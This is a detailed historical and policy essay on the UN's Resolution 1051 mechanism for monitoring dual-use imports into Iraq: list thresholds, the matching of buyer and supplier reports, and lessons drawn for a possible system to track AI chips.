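# The UN's import notification system for Iraq under Resolution 1051, and whether one like it could track AI chips

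## Why the United Nations watched Iraq's imports

On 27 March 1996 the United Nations Security Council approved a system for monitoring Iraq's imports. Resolution 1051 required Iraq, and every state whose companies sold to Iraq, to report planned sales of certain goods to a joint office in New York before shipment. These reports, called notifications, were not requests for permission. They covered dual-use goods, which have ordinary civilian uses but which Iraq could also have used to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or long-range missiles. A fermenter, for example, can grow cultures for a vaccine or a germ weapon, and a machine tool can cut parts for a pump or a missile. UN inspectors in Iraq could then inspect the goods.

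The system's founding document, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995), calls it the export/import monitoring mechanism and notes that no other export or import control of the time included on-site inspection rights. That makes it a useful case for thinking about how to track AI chips, the processors built for training or running large AI models. These chips are also commercial goods that cross borders in ordinary trade, and governments concerned about them worry about who ends up using them and for what.

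### The embargo and the ceasefire terms

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. In *Resolution 661* (1990), adopted four days later, the UN Security Council ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq. The ban covered imports, exports and transfers of money, with exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Thirteen members voted in favour, none voted against, and Cuba and Yemen abstained. The Council also set up the 661 Committee, made up of all its members, to oversee the embargo. The committee later gained the power to approve exceptions.

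After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* of 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, the factories that made them, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. Iraq accepted within days, and the Council confirmed before the end of April that the ceasefire was in effect.

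Besides having its existing weapons destroyed, Iraq had to promise never to acquire such weapons again. That promise had no end date, so the Council asked for a plan to monitor it. The trade rules in Resolution 687 also combined temporary and open-ended restrictions. The Council would review the ban on civilian sales to Iraq every sixty days. It would drop its ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, once Iraq had disarmed and the Council had approved a scheme for compensating the victims of the invasion. The ban on selling Iraq the forbidden weapons was exempt from the Council's regular reviews of the trade bans. The Council was therefore planning for an Iraq that had oil money and could buy chemicals and factory equipment on the world market, but was still forbidden to make those weapons with them.

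Two organisations shared the work. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created for the purpose, handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an existing body in Vienna that checks on civilian nuclear material around the world, handled the nuclear programme. In *Resolution 715*, adopted unanimously on 11 October 1991, the Council gave each of them a long-term monitoring plan to carry out. It also asked them and the 661 Committee to design a way to monitor future sales to Iraq.

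UNSCOM's and the IAEA's responsibilities overlapped, because UNSCOM kept the right to choose extra sites for inspection, including nuclear ones, and supplied the IAEA with expertise and logistics. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, described turf battles that made the collaboration tense and sometimes openly hostile, though individual inspectors mostly got on. He thought UNSCOM should have led on everything. His time as an UNSCOM inspector may have influenced that view, but the difficulty was real, and it would have been worse for exporting governments trying to work out which agency to notify about each item. The mechanism's designers avoided this problem by having governments send all notifications to a joint unit of the two bodies at UN headquarters.

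Iraq delayed monitoring by refusing to acknowledge Resolution 715 for two years, until 26 November 1993. The UN Secretary-General's *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) records that UNSCOM carried out 44 inspections in the thirty months before Iraq gave in. In the ten months afterwards it carried out or began 29, all but five of them to set up monitoring. The inspectors were listing every dual-use item in Iraq that they could identify, tagging the items, and writing a monitoring file for each of the some 30 missile, 50 chemical and 75 biological sites that held them.

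An inventory like that starts to go out of date as soon as new goods arrive. UNSCOM's plan therefore included import notifications alongside inspections, cameras and surveillance flights, and the Secretary-General's report conceded that none of these would be enough on its own to give confidence in the system.

### What Iraq had bought before 1991

Iraq had built its weapons programmes largely with imports. The fullest official account is *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. UNMOVIC found that more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major technology, equipment and materials for the chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, and dozens of shipping intermediaries helped deliver the goods. Only some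 of the suppliers knew what Iraq would do with their products.

These figures leave out the nuclear programme, which lay outside UNMOVIC's mandate. They are also hard for an outsider to check. A later version of the same history, UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, withholds the names of supplier countries and companies and relies on Iraq's own 2002 declaration. Still, UN inspectors had by then spent years comparing Iraqi declarations with suppliers' records, so the broad picture of Iraq's dependence on imports is not in much doubt.

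The chemical programme depended most heavily on imports. Iraq imported about 95 per cent of its precursors, the chemicals from which it made warfare agents. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not as dedicated weapons plants. In the early 1980s Iraq hired a foreign company to conduct tests outside Iraq of artillery shells and rocket warheads filled with harmless stand-ins for chemical agents. When the designs worked, Iraq bought the parts for 50,000 shells and 25,000 rockets from the same company.

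The biological programme instead took most of the equipment it needed from Iraqi facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes, because by the late 1980s the programme was having trouble importing equipment. It also made warfare agents at a plant that a foreign contractor had built to produce foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. An honest exporter and a careful licensing officer could have examined the original sales and found nothing wrong, because the misuse came years later. To catch it, someone would have had to keep monitoring the equipment after delivery.

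The purpose of other purchases was hard to tell even from seeing the goods. Iraq's nuclear programme needed electromagnets 4.5 metres across to enrich uranium by a method from the 1940s that most Western analysts had stopped looking for. Tucker recounts that Iraq ordered them as rough castings from a European foundry and machined them to specification at home.

But the purchases also left records that inspectors could check against Iraq's claims. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq could account for only 22 tons. Iraqi officials said the other 17 had gone to regional health clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year. Hospitals also buy media in packages of a kilogram or less, because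 it spoils soon after opening, while Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Most of the media were the wrong types for hospital diagnosis but suitable for growing anthrax. UNSCOM pressed Iraq with this evidence, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to parts of its offensive biological programme.

Supplier records also helped indirectly. Iraqi officials knew that the inspectors had obtained information from some foreign companies, but not which companies or how much. UNMOVIC reports that the officials sometimes declared suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. This is a good argument for asking the buyer and the seller separately, as the mechanism later did.

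### How Iraq got round export licensing

In the 1970s and early 1980s Iraq had little need to disguise its purchases, because no international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological goods or missile technology. An Iraqi buyer opened an account at the Central Bank of Iraq or the state-owned Rafidain Bank, arranged a matching account at a bank abroad and signed a contract. The supplier then shipped the goods.

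This changed in 1984, when a UN investigation found that chemical weapons had been used in the war between Iran and Iraq. Several governments began to require licences for exporting certain chemicals. In 1985 some of them began coordinating their rules in an informal club, the Australia Group, and later in the decade its members extended the rules to dual-use equipment. In 1987 seven states set up a similar arrangement for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime. It covered missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and the technology behind them.

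The controls partly worked. Iraq's chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, its biological programme failed to buy fermenters for a dedicated weapons plant, and a joint project with another country for a two-stage missile suffered. Iraq later acknowledged that the controls had significantly affected its programmes.

Iraq also adapted to export controls by moving much of its buying to companies and subsidiaries in countries that had no such controls yet or did not enforce them. It stockpiled some goods before the rules tightened further. According to UNMOVIC, it also tried to buy foreign companies to get their technology. It disguised orders by placing them through civilian bodies. The State Organization for Oil Refineries and Gas Industry handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme, while the ministries of agriculture, oil and health bought laboratory supplies for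 the biological one.

Iraq used a chain of intermediaries to buy the most sensitive goods. Licensing officers usually relied on an end-user certificate, a document that states who will use the goods. An Iraqi front organisation would therefore go to a broker with an office in a third country, where the broker could obtain a certificate naming a non-Iraqi buyer. The broker engaged a foreign trading company, which placed the order, so the manufacturer never dealt with an Iraqi. Freight companies then moved the goods through several countries, a practice called transshipment, which can hide a cargo's true destination. The last freight company delivered the goods to one of Iraq's neighbours, and an Iraqi shipping company drove them over the border. Sometimes Iraq also avoided banks by paying in cash, which its intelligence officers handed over abroad.

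All this raised the price considerably, but Iraq had oil and could pay. It acquired more than 1,000 tons of precursor chemicals through such chains. In one case it obtained several hundred tons of a key precursor with a single false certificate.

UNMOVIC concluded that licensing slowed Iraq down but could not stop it, because officials approved exports based on end-user certificates that they could not check on site. It recommended combining national export controls, an international notification system and inspections inside the country. As an inspection agency, UNMOVIC could be expected to recommend inspections, but it is hard to see what else would have worked against a false certificate, since the paperwork appeared to be in order and the exporting government had no right to visit the place where the goods were supposed to be.

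### Why the system started before sanctions ended

The planners intended the notification system for the period after the embargo, since Iraq could legally import very little while the embargo lasted. On 13 May 1994 Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, sent the 661 Committee a joint proposal from UNSCOM and the IAEA. He wanted to keep sanctions and the notification system entirely separate. The Committee would decide on the sale of an item as long as sanctions covered it, and the item would pass to the notification system once the Council lifted them. The UN Secretary-General reported that October that UNSCOM meant to recruit its export and import specialists only when an easing of sanctions was in sight.

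If the UN Security Council had lifted sanctions before setting up the reporting system, Iraq could have imported goods unobserved in between. The text sent to the Council in December 1995 therefore required the mechanism to be in place before any decision to relax the embargo on the goods it covered.

By then Iraq's trade was about to grow anyway. On 14 April 1995 the Council had adopted Resolution 986, the basis of the oil-for-food programme. The resolution, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every ninety days. Buyers paid into an account under UN control, from which Iraq could buy food, medicine and other approved civilian goods. Part of the money would cover the running costs of UNSCOM, which had expected to run out of funds at the end of 1994.

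UNMOVIC says the UN went ahead with the mechanism because it expected trade to grow, and adds that some dual-use goods, such as vaccines, were already entering Iraq legally under the embargo. But Ekéus had submitted his proposal eleven months before Resolution 986, so the oil money better explains when the UN went ahead than why he proposed the mechanism.

Because the system started early, Ekéus's separation did not hold. Under Resolution 1051, the 661 Committee still decided whether Iraq could buy an item at all, and the notifications ran alongside. The system was meant for an Iraq that traded freely but operated entirely under an embargo, and anyone who uses it as a model for open commerce has to allow for that.

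In the UN Security Council's debate on the resolution, one delegate who supported the notification system argued that it would be in Iraq's own interest once Iraq had complied, because it would encourage other states and companies to trade with Iraq. Tucker, writing the same year, doubted that governments would keep paying for the monitoring after sanctions ended. Neither view was tested, because the inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and the sanctions stayed until 2003.

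### Main dates, 1990 to 2003

- **2 August 1990:** Iraq invades Kuwait.
- **6 August 1990:** Resolution 661 imposes the trade embargo and creates the 661 Committee.
- **3 April 1991:** Resolution 687 sets the disarmament terms and divides the work between UNSCOM and the IAEA.
- **11 October 1991:** Resolution 715 approves the long-term monitoring plans and calls for a way to monitor future sales to Iraq.
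- **26 November 1993:** Iraq accepts Resolution 715.
- **14 April 1995:** Resolution 986 authorises the oil-for-food programme.
- **27 March 1996:** Resolution 1051 approves the export/import monitoring mechanism.
- **20 May 1996:** Iraq and the UN sign the agreement that allows oil sales to begin.
- **December 1998:** UNSCOM's inspectors leave Iraq.
- **17 December 1999:** Resolution 1284 replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.
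- **May 2002:** Resolution 1409 frees most civilian trade and introduces the Goods Review List, a list of items that still need individual scrutiny.
- **November 2002:** Resolution 1441 gives Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and inspectors return.
- **March 2003:** The inspectors leave shortly before the US-led invasion.
- **May 2003:** Resolution 1483 ends the sanctions except those on arms. The duty to notify under Resolution 1051 formally stays in force, as UNMOVIC points out.

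## Deciding which goods must be reported

The mechanism's designers needed a list of covered goods that customs officers could apply. They started from the annexes to the October 1991 monitoring plans, which named the items to watch inside Iraq and were also meant to serve for import reports. But many entries described only a general kind of equipment, and a customs officer may have only an invoice to judge by, unlike an inspector, who can see the machine and ask what it does.

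UNSCOM noticed the problem while it was developing the mechanism. With help from international experts, it rewrote its chemical, biological and missile annexes, which appeared in March 1995 in the UN Security Council's *Plan for Future Ongoing Monitoring and Verification of Iraq's Compliance* (1995). UNSCOM told the Council that the new annexes made the old ones precise without materially changing them. The IAEA revised its nuclear list in the same month. The new annexes and the nuclear list together became the 1051 list.

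The list overlapped with existing export controls, but UNSCOM also drew on what Iraq had used. The chemical annex had 63 entries for dual-use chemicals, including chlorine and isopropanol (rubbing alcohol). Another 19 entries covered chemicals that Iraq could obtain only by special exception. These included sarin and other nerve agents, but also thiodiglycol, a commercial solvent from which Iraq had made mustard gas. The main biological list included anthrax, smallpox and *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium. UNSCOM acknowledged that not everything on this list met the World Health Organization's criteria for dangerous microbes. It probably included *B. subtilis* because weapons laboratories use it as a harmless stand-in for anthrax.

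Exporters could look up reportable goods in the *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*, which gave every item a code and listed the names under which companies sold it. Sulphur had more than fifty such names, including brimstone and sulphur ointment.

### What the thresholds separated

Many entries had a technical threshold, such as a size or strength, below which nobody had to report the item. UNSCOM and the IAEA mostly published these thresholds without explaining them, so readers have to infer the reasons from the weapons concerned.

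A chemical reactor vessel had to be reported if it held 50 litres or more and resisted corrosion. The annex counted a vessel as corrosion-resistant if every surface touching the chemicals was made of glass, tantalum, silver, a high-nickel alloy or one of several other listed materials. Some nerve agent precursors corrode ordinary steel, so this condition picked out vessels suited to making them. The volume limit separated production equipment from laboratory glassware, but it was low, and many legitimate makers of drugs and pesticides use larger vessels.

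The missile annex set two size limits for the mixers that blend solid rocket fuel under vacuum. The entry did not cover mixers under 110 litres. Exporters had to report those of 110 to 210 litres, and Iraq could not have larger ones. The ceasefire terms probably explain why mixers in the middle range were reported rather than banned. Iraq could still build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so it had a lawful use for some rocket fuel, but a very large mixer would have suited the motors of bigger missiles.

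In the nuclear area, exporters had to report aluminium alloy tubes more than 75 millimetres across if the metal could reach a strength of 460 megapascals. Tubes like these can be used in a gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled cylinder. According to the *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*, the cylinders normally measure 75 to 400 millimetres across and spin at 300 metres per second or more, and weaker metal would burst. The rule applied whether the alloy reached that strength before or after heat treatment, so a buyer could not avoid a report by ordering soft tubes and hardening them later.

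The biological threshold for sprayers was less successful. Crop sprayers and similar equipment had to be reported if they put out more than 1 litre of liquid or 10 grams of dry material a minute. This excluded small laboratory devices but covered almost every sprayer that a farmer would pull behind a tractor. UNSCOM had good reason to worry about such equipment. Its *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) recounts that Iraq had modified commercial insecticide sprayers carried by helicopters to spread biological agents, and that an Iraqi document described successful tests in August 1988.

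Some entries had no threshold. Sulphur, mixtures containing it, and growth media had to be reported in any quantity. A minimum package size for growth media could have separated hospital supplies from the drums that Iraq had bought in 1988, which would have spared hospitals some paperwork. But it would also have shown Iraq that it could avoid reports by paying more for small packages.

The wording of an entry could matter as much as its numbers. The *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq* contained a compendium of definitions with the same legal status as the annexes. It distinguished equipment "designed or modified" for a purpose from equipment "usable in" it, which had to suit the purpose but did not have to be adapted for it. A manufacturer knows what it designed a product for. But the list also included wind tunnels usable for missile systems, without specifying a size or speed,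 so a manufacturer had to judge what somebody else could do with its product, and two competent engineers could easily disagree about that.

### Why Iraq had to report more than its suppliers

Under the terms the UN Security Council approved, Iraq had to report every item in the plans and annexes, even those described only generically, but supplier governments had to report only the items that the annexes identified specifically. A note to the mechanism listed the paragraphs covering those items.

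The two duties were similar for missiles because the note included both paragraphs that listed missile items. They differed more for biology, where UNSCOM had written a general list and a narrower appendix, and only the appendix applied to exporters.

| Biological item | General list (Iraq) | Appendix (supplier governments) |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes | WHO risk groups II, III and IV | Groups III and IV only |
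| Vaccines | For microbes in groups II, III and IV | For microbes in groups III and IV only |
| Crop sprayers | Any | Above 1 litre of liquid or 10 grams of dry material a minute |
| Shakers for growing cultures | Any | Total flask capacity above 5 litres |
| Milling equipment | Any pharmaceutical mill | Mills that grind to 10 microns or finer |

The designers wanted governments to report everything of interest without creating more data than anyone could handle. They could also reasonably ask Iraq to report more than other governments, because it was under a disarmament obligation and knew what it wanted the goods for.

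The rules were not entirely consistent. UNSCOM's March 1995 annex tied Iraq's own reports of biological imports to the appendix. On that reading, Iraq would not have had to report a shipment of measles vaccine in advance, because measles is in risk group II. The vaccine would have appeared only in the declarations Iraq made about its sites every January and July. The mechanism's wording is broader and later, and it is the wording the Council approved in Resolution 1051, so it probably prevailed, although the vaccine's supplier did not have to report the shipment under either text.

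This difference complicates any comparison of the two sides' reports. Suppose Iraq reports a shipment to the joint unit and the supplier's government does not. If the shipment is a 200-litre corrosion-resistant vessel, someone on the supplier's side has failed to report it and the unit should ask why. If it is measles vaccine, the supplier's side had no duty to report it. The unit therefore has to classify each shipment before it can interpret a missing supplier report. A report from the supplier alone is easier to interpret, because Iraq had to report everything that suppliers had to report.

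More seriously, if Iraq left out an item that only Iraq had to report, comparing the reports would not reveal the omission, because there would be no second report. Iraq's wider reporting duty gave UNSCOM more information, but for those extra goods UNSCOM had to rely on Iraq's honesty or on inspectors finding the goods themselves.

### Whether the list was too wide

By October 1998, UNSCOM had more than two years' experience with the mechanism and four years' experience monitoring Iraq. It told the Security Council that parts of the list were causing problems.

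Sulphur was the clearest case. It is a raw material for mustard gas, but Iraq held more than 2 million tonnes of it. About 4,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals were eliminated under UNSCOM's supervision, according to *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), a review for the Council led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim. A one per cent error in measuring the sulphur would have been 20,000 tonnes, five times as much, so even perfect import reports could not have revealed a diversion on the scale of a weapons programme. Monitoring the intermediate chemicals used to turn sulphur into mustard gas, such as the sulphur chlorides and thiodiglycol, would have made more sense, since fewer people need them and they were on the list anyway.

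Crop sprayers posed a different problem, because the danger was real but the legitimate users were farmers in many places. Inspectors can return to a vaccine plant to check a fermenter they tagged earlier, but a sprayer moves from field to field. At the time, UNSCOM's 11 biological inspectors in Iraq already had 1,335 tagged items to monitor. Droplet size might have been a better threshold than flow rate, since fine droplets reach the lungs and farmers usually want coarser ones that land on the crop. This would not have solved the problem entirely, because a buyer can change the nozzles.

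UNSCOM also reported that it was reassessing the mechanism to avoid difficulties over which items were notifiable. It did not say who was having difficulties, but supplier governments are the most likely, because they had to classify goods they might never see. The mechanism's designers had planned for disagreements with these governments. UNSCOM or the IAEA would first consult the government in confidence, and either side could then take the matter to the Council or the 661 Committee.

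The number of reports was not yet a problem. The joint unit had been notified of only about 60 actual or potential transactions in the previous six months. But the embargo was still limiting trade, and UNSCOM expected purchases of dual-use items to expand dramatically once the Council changed the sanctions. UNSCOM proposed to clarify some entries and to raise some thresholds where it judged this safe.

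Raising thresholds lets a buyer get more equipment without a report, because they generally applied to each item and not to a buyer's total. Iraq could have bought ten 49-litre vessels without a supplier's report, but a single 490-litre vessel would have required one. The case for a wide list was strongest in biology. Amorim's panel noted that simple equipment, most of it dual-use, is enough to make biological agents, and that Iraq had the knowledge to make them quickly and in volume. Iraq's earlier programme had also taken equipment from civilian facilities, so a list limited to specialised machinery would have missed much of the relevant equipment.

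On this evidence, UNSCOM could have dropped sulphur from the list at little risk. It was right to list fermenters of any size and reactor vessels of 50 litres or more, because both stay in one place and inspectors can check them. Whether to list sprayers is harder to decide. Inspectors can at least see from the reports when Iraq is buying far more sprayers than its farms need, even if nobody can follow each machine.

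### How the list changed in 2001

UNSCOM's monitoring plan let it revise the annexes listing the goods without a new resolution, but it had to inform the Council first and then Iraq. In March 1995 it announced that it would notify Iraq of the new annexes in 30 days unless the Council instructed it otherwise, so the changes could take effect without a vote. The mechanism also called for consulting interested states and gave two grounds for amendment, experience and new technology. The second ground soon applied, as UNSCOM reported in 1998 that technical developments had made some of the items easier to acquire.

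The next full revision of the lists was slow. The Council asked for it in Resolution 1284 of December 1999, and a year later set a deadline of 5 June 2001. UNMOVIC's *Fourth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) says that UNMOVIC experts met government representatives in New York that February to discuss the chemical and biological lists, and planned similar talks about the missile list. UNMOVIC sent the Council the finished lists on 1 June, in document S/2001/560. According to its *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001), it notified all states on 29 June, and the lists came into force on 13 July.

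The revision replaced the chemical, biological and missile lists of 1995. UNMOVIC's two reports explain the procedure but do not list the changes, so it is unclear from them whether sulphur and crop sprayers stayed on. The IAEA had submitted its new nuclear list on the same day, but without a starting date. It chose 1 September only in August, as Annan (2001) told the Council in *Letter dated 23 August 2001 from the Secretary-General*. So for seven weeks exporters had to use the new chemical, biological and missile lists with the old nuclear one. This was awkward because some materials appeared on more than one list. Maraging steel, a very strong alloy, had one strength threshold as a missile material and a higher one as a centrifuge material.

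Nearly three years passed between UNSCOM's report of difficulties and the new lists, partly because UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in that time. A similar delay would matter more for AI chips, which change much more in three years than steel or fermenters do. By 2001 the contents of the lists also affected more than notification, because the UN Security Council's *Proposed Goods Review List (GRL)* (2001) included everything on them.

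### Signs that a list needs changing

A list is too wide if it includes goods whose reports would not lead inspectors to visit a site, tag an item or question a purchase. Other warning signs are large existing stocks (as with sulphur), users too scattered to visit, and a steady stream of undeclared items that turn out to have innocent uses. UNSCOM's chemical and biological teams kept finding dual-use items that Iraq should have declared. A shorter list would have made it easier to tell whether Iraq was hiding items or had just been careless.

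A list that is too narrow is harder to recognise than one that is too broad, because the missing goods generate no reports. Buyers may place many orders just below a threshold, for example for 49-litre vessels if reporting starts at 50 litres. They may also switch from finished equipment to parts or unfinished pieces, as Iraq did when it bought rough castings for its enrichment magnets. Inspectors have to look beyond the listed items to notice these purchases. The buyer has to report more than suppliers do, so its reports may show purchases that suppliers should perhaps have to report too.

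When an entry is vague, exporters keep asking whether a product counts, or two governments classify the same machine differently. Missing reports can also be a sign of a vague entry, if the operator sorts them by item as well as by country. The wording is probably at fault if many suppliers fail to report the same item, but the operator should look at the supplier when a single one fails to report many different items.

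## Collecting two reports of each shipment and comparing them

The joint unit in New York wanted two reports of each listed shipment, one from Iraq and one from the supplier's government, so that it could compare them. To do that, it had to recognise when two forms filled in separately described the same goods. Much of the procedure that the UN Security Council approved in March 1996 dealt with matching these forms.

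Suppose that early in 1997 a veterinary institute near Baghdad orders a 300-litre fermenter from a European manufacturer to make a livestock vaccine. Both sides have to report fermenters of any size. The 661 Committee also has to approve the sale, because the embargo is still in force.

### One fermenter, step by step

Under the mechanism, Iraq was to file first, as early in a transaction as possible, and UNSCOM set a minimum of 60 days' notice for biological items. If the institute expects the fermenter on 1 June, Iraq's form is due by 2 April. Iraqi officials deliver it to the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, the inspectors' base in the city, and staff there forward it to New York.

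*Article III* (Pearson, 1998), a paper on what the treaty banning biological weapons could borrow from other trade controls, reprints the details UNSCOM required for biological imports. Iraq had to give the type and quantity of equipment, the exporter and its country, the importing organisation, and the place and time of entry. It also had to name the site that would use the equipment and state the purpose, so inspectors knew where to go and what they should find there.

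The joint unit then gives the transaction a unique number, which everyone uses in later correspondence instead of repeating the description. The number also helps when buyer and seller use different words for the same item, for example if the institute orders a "fermenter" and the manufacturer's catalogue calls it a "bioreactor".

Iraq had to pass the number to the supplier and make sure the supplier understood its part in the process. So the institute sends the number to the manufacturer, which tells its government about the sale. Each government could decide how to collect this information, for instance by requiring an export licence. The government then fills in its own form, which differs from Iraq's. It names the supplier, the item, the end user or addressee, and the expected dispatch date, and adds anything else it knows that might help. The form has to reach New York before the fermenter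 leaves the country where it was made.

If the institute decides in April that it needs 500 litres instead of 300, Iraq and the manufacturer's government must each report the change when they learn of it. If only one does, the joint unit will have one government's report listing a 300-litre fermenter and the other's listing a 500-litre fermenter under the same number. It then has to find out whether someone forgot to send a correction or is hiding the larger vessel.

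Iraq also had to keep contracts, shipping documents and bank papers for every import it had to report. One full set stayed at the point of entry and another at the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors. Copies travelled with the goods, so an inspector who came across the fermenter on the road from the border could ask the driver for its papers. The institute had to keep the technical documents on site.

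If the manufacturer's government insisted that the vessel was a brewing tank and needed no report, UNSCOM would first consult that government confidentially, as in any dispute over the list. The same procedure applied to disagreements about whether Iraq was allowed to have an item at all.

### Who could see the reports

Only UNSCOM and the IAEA could see the forms, which contained commercial secrets such as who was selling what to whom. Secrecy also helped inspectors get information, since UNMOVIC found that governments handed over their most sensitive information about Iraq's purchases only once they were satisfied that the inspectors were keeping it secure. But it meant that outsiders could not check the comparisons and had to rely on the summaries that UNSCOM and the IAEA sent the Council every six months.

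The joint unit stored the reports on paper and in a database, and compared them with inspection results and Iraq's other declarations. It also wanted to know about sales that governments had refused, since a refused order could reveal what Iraq was trying to build.

### When the two sides began reporting

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051 (1996)* gave Iraq sixty days, until 26 May 1996, to start reporting. Other states had no fixed date and would start once the UN Secretary-General and the head of the IAEA had told the Council that they were satisfied with states' preparations.

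The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), which contains UNSCOM's progress report for that October, describes how they reached that judgement. UNSCOM sent every state its handbook of reportable goods on 7 May. On 18 July Ekéus wrote to the Council's members and Iraq's former major suppliers that he would recommend starting the system on 1 October unless UNSCOM received enough written indications by 15 September that it could not work by the start date. Only one government replied that it was not ready, and reporting by other states began on 1 October 1996.

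Counting governments that didn't reply as ready was a weak test, because a government with no procedure for collecting its exporters' reports could also leave the letter unanswered. Ekéus had also written mainly to the old suppliers, although it was more important to check the preparations of governments with weak export controls.

For the four months between the two dates, only Iraq had a duty to report, so the joint unit had nothing to compare Iraq's forms with. A UN member state had supplied the unit's database, but office space was short. UNSCOM had received no additional space at UN headquarters since 1991, although its staff had tripled, and it reported that the shortage severely limited its ability to bring in experts for the unit.

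Pearson reports that by April 1997 the unit had handled about 80 forms for some 30 transactions, or more than two per transaction, partly because one deal could include several items with different delivery dates. The unit therefore had to check that the forms from the two sides covered the same items and deliveries, not just that each side had sent one.

### The four possible results

| Who reports the shipment | What this suggests | Innocent explanations |
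|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Neither side is hiding the purchase, though one may be hiding a detail if the forms differ | For differing forms: typing errors, different units, a correction that only one side has sent |
| Exporter only | Iraq may be hiding the purchase | Iraq's form is late; the sale fell through before Iraq filed; the unit failed to match two descriptions of the same item |
| Iraq only | The supplier may be evading its own government, or that government may not be collecting reports | Only Iraq had to report the item; the supplier did not know that the goods were going to Iraq; the sale fell through |
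| Neither side | Nothing, because no form exists to raise a question; the goods may be smuggled | Both sides misread the list |

Matching reports show that the parties agree about a sale, but they indicate little about how Iraq will later use the goods, as the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant shows.

The most useful warning was an exporter's report with no matching report from Iraq, partly because it came before shipment. Suppose the manufacturer's government tells the joint unit on 20 April that the fermenter will leave on 5 May, and Iraq's form, already 18 days late, still hasn't arrived. The unit can question Iraq while the fermenter is still in Europe, and if the answer is unconvincing, inspectors can meet the shipment at the border.

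However, the joint unit was most likely to make a mistake when an exporter's form seemed to have no Iraqi counterpart. The unit issued the number on the basis of Iraq's first report, so an exporter's form for a sale Iraq had not reported would normally arrive without a number. Staff would have to search the Iraqi forms by description, supplier and date before they could be confident that Iraq had not reported the sale.

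When only Iraq reported a shipment, it was at least not hiding the purchase, and the right government for the unit to question was the supplier's. One missing form could be an oversight. But if Iraq kept reporting purchases from a country whose government never sent any forms, that government probably had no working system for collecting them, and the lack of forms would be very weak evidence that its exporters had shipped nothing else to Iraq.

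### How often honest reports disagree

Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, give an idea of how many mismatches to expect in ordinary trade. Members declare how much of certain chemicals they traded with each other in the previous year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the figures. The treaty divides chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and some of their closest precursors. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more civilian uses, and industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

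The OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members in 2023. Of the 807 with declared quantities above the treaty's reporting threshold, 567 (70 per cent) showed discrepancies, which involved 89 countries. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports discrepancies in 581 of 817 such transfers (71 per cent) for 2019 and describes the rates for previous years as consistent with this.

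These differences are too large to come from rounding. The OPCW records a discrepancy only if one side declares an above-threshold amount and the other declares nothing, or if the two figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold ranges from 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemical to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

Most of the causes of discrepancies listed in the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) are mundane. Officials mistype figures, enter litres as kilograms or confuse kilograms with tonnes. They can also misread "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in countries that use the comma as a decimal point. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer count its cargo in different years, creating a discrepancy in both. Exporters sometimes name as the destination a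 country that the goods only passed through, and governments may not know what moves through their free ports.

One of the OPCW's examples shows how a comparison can produce discrepancies even when both countries' declarations are accurate. A country exports 58 tonnes of a mixture and declares it under the mixture's own registry number. The importing country declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 tonnes and 35.4 tonnes. The ingredients add up to 58 tonnes, but the comparison produces three discrepancies, one for each registry number.

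Two countries may also count the same trade differently. One may include mixtures with as little as 10 per cent of a chemical while the other starts at 30 per cent. Their totals can differ even when they use the same rule. If both governments ignore companies that trade less than a tonne, and several small exporters sell to one large importer, the importing government counts sales that the exporting government has left out.

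The joint unit could have avoided some of these problems. It compared individual transactions instead of annual totals, so a shipment at the end of the year caused no special difficulty. A shared transaction number would also have let it match two reports that named the mixture differently. Reporting under the treaty's Schedule 1 supports this. Both governments have to notify each Schedule 1 transfer separately and in advance, much as under the Iraqi mechanism, and for 2023 both did so for 28 of 29 transfers. But there were few transfers, involving only 17 countries, so careful handling may explain the result as much as the procedure does.

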